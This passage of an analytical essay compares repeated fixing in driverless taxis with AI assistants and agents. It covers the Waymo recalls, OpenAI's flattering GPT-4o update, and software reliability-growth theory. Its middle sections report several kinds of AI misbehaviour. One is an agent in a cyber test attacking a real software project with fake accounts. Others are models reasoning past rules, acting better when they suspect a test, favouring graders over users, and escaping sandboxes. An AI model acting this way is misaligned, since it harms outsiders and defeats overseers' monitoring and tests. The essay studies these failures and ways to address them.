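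On freeways, observation and the quick restrictions in spring worked. In May, Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after seven taxis entered closed lanes. But the April diagnosis was too narrow, and the checks before the June return did not establish that the taxis could handle the closures they would meet in the autumn. Waymo also reacted more slowly to the recurrences than in May. It responded to eight incidents over five weeks with another update and kept the taxis on the freeways.

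Waymo could have prevented this delay by promising, before the return, to withdraw after a single entry into a closed lane. The first October entry would then have been enough to stop the service, and the remaining seven incidents might not have happened. Waymo could also have allowed freeway driving in one area first, and calculated failures per closure passed by matching its taxis' routes with highway authorities' lists of planned closures.

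### Waymo's defence and its critics

Waymo argues that neither the school-bus fault nor the closed-lane incidents caused a collision, that its cars crash far less than human drivers do, and that it recalled the cars voluntarily. Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* reports that when the company announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said Waymo had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That figure is relevant because the danger near a school bus is mainly to children on foot. Human drivers also set a low standard here. In the January case in Austin, five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the taxi moved.

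Eleven entries into closed lanes without a collision are too few to show that collisions are rare. By the usual 95 percent standard, the true rate could still be almost one collision in every four entries. Workers and machinery may be in those lanes, and a taxi travelling at freeway speed could easily kill someone.

"Voluntary" means that the regulator did not order the recall. But before the school-bus recall, Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, had emailed Waymo to ask whether it had fixed the software and whether it planned to file a recall. A company asked this knows that the regulator may take further action if it says no. Waymo still deserves credit for repairing the cars before filing, and such recalls put useful details on the public record.

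The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving while students were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused, which is hard to defend. The company knew of a specific fault, the people at risk were children, and pausing for a few hours on school days would have removed most of the danger until there was enough evidence about whether the hotfix worked. Waymo twice voluntarily restricted its freeway driving, even though that also cost it business. The violation on 1 December came after the company had finished its repair.

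Koopman objects to phased updates in general because they expose other road users to undue risk, and the objection applies to the freeway case too. Construction workers near Burlingame were in effect part of the test of the 6 November update. But without updates the old fault would have remained, so the objection is a stronger argument against keeping taxis on the freeway during the repair than against fixing the fault in stages.

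The California DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the November incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions. According to KQED, the ban covers testing as well as service and will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. The DMV was right to put the burden of proof on Waymo after three unsuccessful sets of changes, though banning testing makes it harder for the company to meet that burden. Waymo can still test in simulation, on a closed course with real cones, and on freeways in other states with a safety driver aboard. To show with 95 percent confidence that its taxis enter fewer than one closure in a thousand, it would need them to encounter about 3,000 varied closures without entering any.

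## Applying the procedure to AI assistants and agents

OpenAI, which makes the assistant ChatGPT, works through much the same cycle as Waymo. It tests a candidate, releases it, watches how people use it and changes it again. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of its language model GPT-4o in about a year. Waymo can judge a closed-lane repair by counting the closures that its taxis pass, but OpenAI has no equally good count for its repairs.

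### What takes the place of the mile

Miles of city driving on similar streets are about equally dangerous. Messages to an assistant vary far more in risk, from a request for a soup recipe to a question about stopping a medicine, so a fault rate of one in 100,000 messages may be trivial or deadly, depending on which messages have the faults.

An agent's failure rate can rise when measured per task but fall when measured per action. Suppose an old release carries out 1,000 tasks of 10 actions each and exceeds its instructions 20 times. Users then trust the new release with tasks of 40 actions each, and it exceeds its instructions 40 times in 1,000 tasks. The rate has doubled per task, from 2 to 4 percent, but halved per action, from 2 to 1 per 1,000. To find out whether the software improved, a developer should give both releases the same tasks, or compare how often each exceeds its instructions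 in one kind of situation, such as when it finds a password it has no permission to use.

In that example, the users changed the exposure. A taxi company decides when to expand into a harder city, but people start using an assistant for new things without the developer's approval. In 2025, OpenAI noticed that many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier.

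Attackers also adapt to fixes, whereas a flood doesn't change when a taxi gets new software. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, describe a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let a specially written email expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. A patch closed it, but someone who wanted the data would then look for another way in. Qi and colleagues add that the same kind of attack does more damage when it targets an agent than when it targets a chatbot, because the chatbot only produces misleading text while the agent may run code or send the data away. An early mistake can also grow over the many steps of a task, so they want evaluators to check the steps as well as the final result.

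An update to an assistant also reaches far more people than an update to a taxi. Waymo's November recall covered 4,488 cars, whereas 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A change in the model's manner affects homework help, legal questions and conversations about personal problems at the same time. But because the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can replace a bad release within about a day.

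### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI's general policy, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release systems in steps so that the company and society can learn from each one before a more powerful one arrives. It argues that no laboratory can foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose system, that schools, employers and lawmakers need time to adjust, and that mistakes do less damage while the systems are still fairly weak. The shift towards personal advice supports the first point, since no test before release could have measured it. OpenAI also writes that its evaluations won't catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems.

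Anthropic put Claude Mythos Preview through a 24-hour review before its staff could use the model widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only after this review, during monitored use inside the company. The institute concludes that developers should rely more on staged deployment and live monitoring than on tests before release.

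But Anthropic's staff found that behaviour without any public release. A developer can learn a great deal about how an agent acts on long tasks by having its own employees use it, and they know the system is unproven. Only public use can show what the public will do with an agent, so the case for iterative deployment is stronger for faults that depend on users than for faults in how the model pursues a task.

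A second objection is that phased updates expose other people to undue risk. Koopman makes this complaint about driverless cars and other road users, but it also applies to anyone whom an assistant's bad advice or an agent's actions might hurt. Some of that harm is irreversible, even if a later update fixes its cause.

The public also depends on what developers disclose. OpenAI admits that it did not announce its April 2025 update to GPT-4o in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes lacked detail about what it had changed. Users who felt that ChatGPT had started agreeing with everything had no easy way to know that the model had changed.

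Finally, learning from a system's release cannot prevent harm that happens before it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks are now emerging during development. The incidents of summer 2026 support this, since they involved models under test or in research rather than products that customers were using.

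Iterative deployment therefore makes the most sense when users can notice a fault and the developer can undo it. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 still went wrong, although it met both conditions about as well as any release could.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

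OpenAI trains such a model partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and introduced fresher data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

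Two changes that are each safe alone can reward flattery when combined. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs ratings count for 20 percent of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. The flattering answer wins once they count for more than a third, and at 40 percent it leads by 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each raise the ratings' share from 20 to 28 percent would both pass when tested separately, but together they would raise it to 36 percent, and the flattering answer would win. Waymo's school-bus fault likewise occurred only with both the courtesy feature and the new predictions.

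OpenAI tested the update in several ways before the release.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on stored questions | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| A specific test for sycophancy | None existed in the release process |

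The A/B test could not have caught the fault, because it measured approval and flattery increases approval. Adding users would only have increased confidence in the wrong result. A taxi company that tests an update on a few cars has less of this problem, because worse driving doesn't usually improve the figures for hard braking. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first public statement, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

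The expert testers came closest to identifying the problem. Some were concerned about the model's tone and style, though they did not call it sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the good metrics than to these concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

The repair was quick. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff could see something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. This was a stopgap, like restricting where taxis may drive. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

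At this scale, even four days is long enough for a rare harm to occur many times. If each of the 500 million weekly users opened ChatGPT on only one day a week, about 285 million people would have used it from Friday to Monday. If the flattery led one person in a million to do something seriously harmful, there would be about 285 cases. There is a 99 percent chance that a trial with 10,000 users would include no such cases.

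OpenAI then changed its release rules. Behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can now block a launch, even if the A/B test looks good and the only evidence of a problem is a proxy measurement or testers' impressions. The company added sycophancy tests to its release process and will release some updates first to volunteers who want to give feedback. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

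The rule on blocking is the most important, because OpenAI already had the warning and lacked a reason to act on it. The new sycophancy test, like an addition to a regression suite, should stop flattery from returning, but it won't catch other traits that nobody thought to measure. The blocking rule will be hard to apply because experienced testers probably find something slightly off in most releases. OpenAI would need to record every such remark and what happened afterwards to learn how much weight they deserve.

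### An agent that acted against a real software project

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and turned the model's cyber safeguards off. In the worst run, the model went outside the exercise and tried to get malicious code into a real software project, using fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. A human rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

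Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5. UK AISI's *Incident Report* puts the total at 10 of 122 runs across all the models in the exercise. Ordinary customers' models come with safeguards, so these are not failure rates for those customers. According to The Record, the institute asked people to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance".

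As a quick remedy, the institute stopped routinely leaving internet access on, much like narrowing a taxi's operating conditions. This protects outsiders during tests but doesn't change the model. To find out what was wrong with the model, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*) replayed the incident without connecting to the real internet.

1. They took the record of the run up to just before the attack and condensed it into a summary, which is how agents normally keep track of long tasks.
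2. They added facts to the summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.
3. They let the model carry on for up to 50 turns, while another program made up realistic responses to its actions.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack was within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

After about four facts were added, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. It still kept attacking in every observed run, even with 16 facts added. When the prompt also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A sample this small is compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 31 percent.

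A developer who tested the model only by asking it questions would have concluded that it understood the rules. Six of the seven models in the replays frequently attacked in situations where their answers to questions indicated that an attack would cause harm. Similarly, a taxi's software could recognise the stop arm in a perception test, and the taxi could still drive past it.

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it favoured conclusions that would let it finish the task. It often concluded that the maintainer was simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, although human programmers who use those tools keep such files too. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported carrying on. They suspect that training which favours finishing the task caused this, but they had too little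 information about Anthropic's training to confirm it. Anthropic gives a similar diagnosis in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and accepts that repairing single incidents is not enough.

Such reasoning also makes the fault harder to detect. Developers use software to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. In a separate incident, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning made them look acceptable. Engineers searching a taxi's log face the same problem if the taxi has recorded a crouching person as a bag.

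### When models recognise a test

The institute also ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises in which attacking an outsider might help. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it did not, the main reason in its chain of thought.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
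| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |

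GPT-5.5's result of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a more capable model might get past the obstacles. OpenAI's later models attacked more often, which fits that explanation.

Anthropic's figure fell from 60 percent for Mythos 5 to 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1, but its newer models also wrote much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment, that is, of whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't confidently credit the fall to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether better training or recognition of the tests explains the fall.

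Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test. If *a* is the share of runs in which it does, and *u* is its rate of misbehaviour in the rest, the testers will observe a rate of

(1 − *a*) × *u*

If Mythos 5.1 recognised 90 percent of the exercises as tests and behaved well in all of those, its observed misbehaviour rate of 0.3 percent would correspond to 3 percent in the exercises it didn't suspect. It would have to recognise 99.5 percent of them to hide an unchanged rate of 60 percent. That seems unlikely, so there was probably some real improvement. But a model may not write down every suspicion, and the exercises it didn't suspect may also have offered less tempting opportunities to misbehave, since an obvious opportunity can reveal that an exercise is a test.

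When a model recognizes tests, they also provide less useful evidence. If a new model completes 1,000 runs without an attack but suspects a test in 950 of them, only 50 runs show how it acts when it thinks the situation is real. By the 3/*n* rule, those 50 runs are compatible with an attack rate of up to 6 percent. Driverless taxis don't have this problem, because their software responds to the same sensor data in the same way on a closed course and on a street.

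A test can also exaggerate the danger if a model attacks because it believes that nobody is real and no harm will be done. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32 percent result is also hard to interpret. The institute still recommends taking such behaviour seriously. In July, Mythos 5 had also described a real person it was targeting as simulated.

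Other tests of the same update gave very different results. In the replays of the July incident, Mythos 5.1 still frequently attacked, perhaps because each replay began with the attack already under way. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports an Anthropic assessment in which severely harmful actions fell from roughly 80 percent of simulated runs with Mythos 5 to about 30 percent with Mythos 5.1. That assessment apparently concerned other incidents, in which Claude had been told that it was in a simulation. The improvement was about 200-fold in one test and less than threefold in another, so a developer who published only one result could badly mislead people about how well the repair worked.

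### Training that rewards pleasing the grader

Suppose a developer finds that its agent attacks outsiders and adds a penalty for such attacks during reinforcement learning. A model that stops attacking outsiders would then get full marks, but so would a model that attacks them only when the grader (the person or program that scores its work) is unlikely to notice. Training can't favour the first model over the second because both get the same scores. If the developer then uses the same grader to test the repair, both models will again get perfect scores.

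The GPT-4o update had already shown a mild version of this. The model was trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it learned to please users at the expense of giving good advice.

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model is trying to please its grader. Suppose researchers teach a model that the grader likes a certain compact way of writing a loop in code, and the model starts using it. It may be trying to score well, or it may have inferred that the user would like this style too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, removes the ambiguity by making what the grader wants conflict with what the user wants. The researchers train the model further on invented documents that present two claims as fact, for example that the grader prefers the compact style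 and that users prefer ordinary loops. They then see which style the model chooses.

The study applied this to versions of o3, an OpenAI model, saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The later versions followed the grader's preferences more, so in that run, more training of this kind increased the weight the model gave to its score relative to what people wanted. The study doesn't show how often released models do this, since they also go through safety training, and choosing the grader's favourite style is not the same as hiding a dangerous fault. But the result makes the second of the two models above a realistic possibility, and it is a reason to distrust a repair that only penalises what the grader can see.

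The method could also help with models that recognise tests, because it changes the model's beliefs before the test instead of trying to disguise the test. A developer could take two copies of a repaired agent and teach both that the company forbids attacks on outsiders. One copy would also learn that graders penalise these attacks, and the other that graders ignore them. If the second copy attacked more often, the repair would depend on what the agent believes about graders and could fail in use.

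Developers should also keep some methods of detecting faults out of training, for the same reason that they withhold test scenarios from the engineers who build a release. One such method is reading the model's chain of thought. If a developer penalised a model for writing that it might be in a test, the model would write this less often even if it still suspected it just as often, and the institute would lose its best evidence about test recognition.

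### OpenAI's pause

A developer that can no longer tell whether its repairs work can stop the cycle, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that in August the company paused some of its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives another reason, which is early evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability in the company's own safety rules.

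The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the controls now in place.

- **Training:** The most advanced training runs have no live internet connection, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment for gaps.
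- **Halting:** A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.
- **Reviews:** A model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it goes from staff to the public.

The reviews resemble Waymo's practice of opening a new service to employees first, but OpenAI's first checkpoint now comes before anyone outside the research team uses the model. That is the right place for it, given where the incidents happened. The 35 seconds are less impressive than they sound, because they are counted from the order. An agent that takes one action a second could take 35 more after the order, and many thousands before it if nobody notices the problem for a few hours.

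The second pause began about a month after OpenAI announced the first. Both followed a model reaching beyond its intended limits, so the August measures evidently had not dealt with the whole class of failure. Waymo's freeway restrictions had the same weakness, and the decisive question in that case was what the company had to show before it resumed. OpenAI partly answered that question for its own training during the second pause. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any such training run continues. But it describes full safety cases as an aspiration and OpenAI's own guidelines as initial, and training resumed three days later.

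The company also decided for itself when to stop and restart, and it lost ground to competitors by stopping. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI now wants all developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before their models pass agreed thresholds. Under a shared rule, a company that paused would lose less ground to competitors, but the proposal does not yet specify the first threshold or what a developer must do to pass it.

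## How far repeated fixing can go

OpenAI resumed its training after both pauses, and Waymo will presumably want to return to the freeways once it has another fix. Both companies expect each round of fixes to reduce the faults in their systems. Engineers call the resulting fall in the failure rate "reliability growth". Under favourable assumptions, they can calculate how slow that fall can be. Most of the limits on repeated fixing arise because real systems break those assumptions in several ways.

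### The worst case when every fix works

Suppose a taxi's software starts with *N* faults, and engineers remove each fault the first time it causes a failure. A fault that causes λ failures per mile remains after *t* miles only if it has not yet caused a failure. Under the Poisson model, the probability of this is e^(−λ*t*), so the fault's expected contribution to the failure rate is then λe^(−λ*t*).

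Frequent faults contribute little to the remaining failure rate because engineers have almost certainly removed them, and very rare faults contribute little because they hardly ever cause a failure. Faults of intermediate frequency contribute the most, as in these figures for a fleet that has driven 100 million miles.

| How often the fault causes a failure | Chance that it is still there | Expected failures per billion miles at that point |
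|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 million miles | 0.005% | 0.005 |
| Once in 100 million miles | 37% | 3.7 |
| Once in a billion miles | 90% | 0.9 |
| Once in 10 billion miles | 99% | 0.1 |

The contribution is largest when λ = 1/*t*, where it equals 1/(*et*), with *e* ≈ 2.718. No fault can contribute more than this, whatever its own rate. Adding up *N* faults gives the bound that Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derived:

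expected failure rate after *t* miles ≤ *N*/(*et*)

With 100 faults and 100 million miles driven, the failure rate is at most 0.37 per million miles. Halving that bound requires doubling the total miles driven. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would need 50 more weeks to halve it once, and another 100 weeks to halve it again.

The bound requires only the number of faults, not a record of past failures. It is also pessimistic, because the true rate reaches it only if every fault has a rate of exactly 1/*t*. If the faults' rates were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, from one failure in a million miles to one in 100 billion, the true rate would be about a quarter of the bound. In a later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield derive a less pessimistic bound from a spread of rates that earlier research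 suggested was realistic.

They also compared the original bound with real failure data. In three experimental programs with 31 known faults in total, most of the times between failures were longer than the bound required. The worst exception came from a fault that an earlier repair had introduced. But the researchers knew the number of faults only because they had already found them. A developer has to estimate it beforehand, for example from the length of the code, and it isn't clear what would count as one fault in a neural network. For a driverless taxi, the formula is therefore more useful for showing how improvement slows down than for producing a number for a safety case.

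It depends on three assumptions.

- **Perfect fixes:** Engineers notice each fault at its first failure and remove it at once.
- **No new faults:** A repair adds nothing harmful and leaves the failure rates of the other faults unchanged.
- **Unchanged use:** The system keeps meeting the same mix of situations.

Engineers often need more than one failure to diagnose a fault. Waymo made three sets of changes without stopping its taxis from entering closed freeway lanes. If each fault has to cause *d* failures before engineers remove it, the bound becomes *d* times as high. If *d* is four, the bound in the example rises from 0.37 to about 1.5 failures per million miles.

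### Many rare faults

Even when fixes work, each one tends to achieve less than the one before. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures from the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, nearly 12 times as much running time, the estimate was 1,054 units, less than four times as long.

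Bishop and Bloomfield's formula limits the running time divided by the average time to failure to at most *N*/*e*, where *N* is the number of faults the program started with. That ratio had reached 70 and was still rising. If the assumptions held, the program started with at least 190 faults, and at least 60 remained after the fixes.

Edward Adams's 1984 study of IBM software helps explain why progress slows. According to Hatton (2001), in *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure*, about 2 percent of the faults Adams studied caused most of the failures. About a third of the faults, for practical purposes, never caused a failure. Littlewood and Strigini put the rate for that third at about one failure in 5,000 years of running.

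Because the spread is uneven, removing a few frequent faults brings most of the benefit. In a large fleet, however, the rare faults that remain can still cause frequent failures. If 3,000 taxis ran day and night, they would accumulate 5,000 years of running in 20 months. A hundred faults that each caused one failure per 5,000 years of running would then produce a failure about every six days, each with a different cause, and removing any one of them would lower the rate by only 1 percent.

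### Repairs that add faults

Hatton also cites Adams's finding that one correction in seven was itself faulty. In a simple model of imperfect repair, each repair has a probability *r* of adding one new fault, which engineers later find and repair in the same way. If the system starts with *N* faults, they eventually have to remove *N*/(1 − *r*) on average. With *r* = 1/7, 100 original faults become about 117, which seems manageable.

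The new faults are more dangerous than their number suggests, because the system has not yet driven enough miles to reveal the ones that cause frequent failures. If a repair adds a fault after *s* miles, that fault can contribute up to 1/(*e*(*t* − *s*)) to the failure rate after *t* miles. One million miles after a bad repair, the new fault alone could cause 0.37 failures per million miles, as many as all 100 original faults could after 100 million miles. Bishop and Bloomfield point out that the difference shrinks with further use. But Littlewood and Strigini stress that a bad fix can make a system worse by any amount, and that a developer can only rule this out by running the system for a long time afterwards without a failure from the fix.

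Further repairs can also eventually do more harm than good. Removing a fault that causes one failure per billion miles prevents only that one failure per billion miles. If one repair in seven adds a fault, and the average new fault causes one failure per 100 million miles, each repair also adds about 1.4 expected failures per billion miles until engineers find the new fault. Littlewood and Strigini cite Adams's data as evidence that some large systems reach a stage where a fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

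Adams concluded that once code had been in use for some hundreds of months, a typical customer did better to repair most faults only after running into them. A taxi company can't simply follow this advice, because its faults may hurt pedestrians. But it can compare the severity of the old fault with that of any new faults the repair is likely to introduce. A change that removes a small chance of killing someone may be worth a few extra cases of hard braking.

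New features add faults too, as Waymo's August 2025 release did with school buses. If each fortnightly release adds one fault on average, and the fleet drives 4 million miles a fortnight, failures will eventually occur about as often as new faults are added, or around 0.25 times per million miles, however diligently engineers fix the faults they find. To get below that rate, the company has to add fewer faults per mile driven, by releasing less often or catching more faults before release.

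### Changes in how people use the system

A fault that only snow can trigger causes no failures in Phoenix, so driving there does not help remove it. Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles in dry cities and then expands to a snowy one, and its software has 20 undiscovered faults that only snow can trigger. After the first million miles in snow, they could still cause up to 7.4 failures per million miles. The fleet would have to drive 20 million miles in snow to bring that upper limit down to 0.37.

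Bishop and Bloomfield expect such setbacks to produce a saw-tooth pattern, in which reliability drops at each new kind of use and then recovers. Their data from a telephone exchange system appear to show this. The system's reliability fell again even after extensive use, apparently because customers were installing new exchanges with different configurations and call patterns.

Littlewood and Strigini see no way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another, because engineers lack a measure of how demanding an environment is for software. Zhao and colleagues similarly treat a move to another country like a major software update, after which the new failure rate is unknown.

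When a fleet is growing, residents can also see little improvement for several years even though each mile is becoming safer. If the fleet stays the same size, the bound on failures per week halves each time the service's age doubles. But if the fleet doubles in size every year, its weekly mileage eventually grows at the same rate as its total mileage, and the bound stops falling. With 100 initial faults, it would level off at about 25 failures a year.

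People may adapt to the system as well. If pedestrians come to expect driverless taxis to stop for them, more may step out without looking. Suppose a taxi fails to stop in one of every 100,000 such cases. If the cases became three times as common, it would hit three times as many people per mile with no change to the software. Engineers would not find the cause by looking only for a faulty update.

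### Decline through approved changes

A system can get worse even if every update passes its test. If the test allows each update a failure rate up to 2 percent higher than the last, ten updates can raise the rate by 22 percent (1.02^10 ≈ 1.22). Fifty updates, or just under two years of fortnightly releases, could multiply it by 2.7. Field data would rarely reveal the increase from a single update, because detecting a 2 percent rise with the usual statistical power takes about 15,000 incidents.

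Drug researchers use the term "bio-creep" for the gradual loss of effectiveness that can occur when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the most recently approved one. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines whether the same could happen to medical AI under rules that approve updates automatically. The FDA had proposed a framework for such rules but had not specified how to decide which updates to approve.

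Their simulations concern software that classifies patients as ill or healthy. Its sensitivity is the share of ill patients it identifies, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. Under the rules, an update passes if tests show it is no more than 5 percentage points worse than an earlier version on either measure and better on at least one. The key choice is which earlier version to use for the comparison.

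In one simulation, the developer kept proposing versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Each step was within the margin, but after two steps both measures had fallen. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternately got worse and better. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

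| Rule | Proposals that slowly get worse | Proposals that improve, then fluctuate |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, within an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing only with the last version led to about nine approvals and a loss of 7 points in the first simulation. Comparing only with the original prevented this, but in the second simulation it let the software lose much of its earlier gain, because a version could be far worse than its predecessor and still beat the original. Only comparing with every approved version did well in both simulations.

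A developer who submits enough bad updates will eventually get one through by luck. The error budget limits how often this happens, allowing an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds. Each proposal uses part of that allowance, and the developer gets that part back when the test drops out of the window. In a variant of the rule, a developer also earns more allowance by showing that a version is clearly better than its predecessors.

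These safeguards delay good updates somewhat. When every proposal was 4 points better than the version in use, average specificity over the whole run was 75.3 percent with the error budget, 77.0 percent with comparison against the last version, and 79.0 percent with automatic approval. All three ended at about 80 percent. This seems a small loss, worth accepting to prevent the decline in the first simulation.

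In the simulation where the ranking of the versions kept changing, the safeguards produced an average specificity of 68.7 percent, compared with 71.1 percent for software that nobody updated. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), notes that such rules control errors only if the distribution of the data stays the same. Driverless taxis would often break that condition as they enter new cities and the seasons change. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a comprehensive review every couple of years, with updates approved automatically in between. The same arrangement would suit a taxi fleet, which could also be reviewed before each large expansion.

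Another safeguard lets developers reuse test data, which are expensive when doctors have to label every scan. Earlier methods reported results only on a coarse scale and required stronger evidence the more updates a developer might try. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), by a team that includes FDA staff, describes a method that also accounts for how similar the updates are. In the team's trials, this method approved substantially more good updates while still controlling the rate of bad ones.

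Bio-creep in medical AI has so far been shown mainly in simulations. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) reports that the vast majority of updates to AI medical devices expanded what the device did or what its maker claimed for it, rather than just improving the existing model. Makers also changed the kinds of input that 21 devices accept and the intended patients for five. Driverless-car companies change their software far more often, so slow decline is probably a more immediate concern for them.

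### What testing alone cannot show

Even if repeated fixing makes a system extremely safe, it may be impossible to prove that it is. Two papers made this argument in 1993 about software in aircraft and other critical systems. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a requirement that the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight be no more than one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours. To see a single failure, testers would typically have to run one copy for over a million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years.

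Butler and Finelli then ask whether a trend of improvement could shorten the test. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate had fallen from 98 percent of inputs to 0.08 percent over five repairs. They fitted a line to this decline and assumed it would continue indefinitely. At ten inputs a second, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear. Zhao and colleagues reject a similar extrapolation for driverless cars. They accept the trend in disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the system, as useful for planning tests but not as a basis for safety decisions.

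Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by Bayesian inference. An assessor who starts with no useful beliefs about a system and sees it run for 1,000 hours without a failure can give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. The assessor would need to see a billion failure-free hours before expecting a billion more.

Driverless cars face a less extreme requirement than aircraft. At 25 miles per hour, the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death in 3.7 million hours, more than 2,500 times the failure rate in Butler and Finelli's example. A large fleet can eventually show that its death rate is lower than the human one. But by the 3/*n* rule, showing the aviation level of safety would take 750 billion miles without a failure, or about 7,000 years at 2 million miles a week.

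The usual reply is that there is evidence besides testing. If engineers keep a program simple and verify it thoroughly, they may have good reason to believe it contains no dangerous faults, which can support confidence over any number of miles. Rushby and colleagues made this argument for aircraft. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such evidence helps but thought it was far from enough. By their formula, if a development method has succeeded in all ten of its previous projects, an assessor who knows nothing else can be only about 92 percent (11/12) confident that it will succeed in the next.

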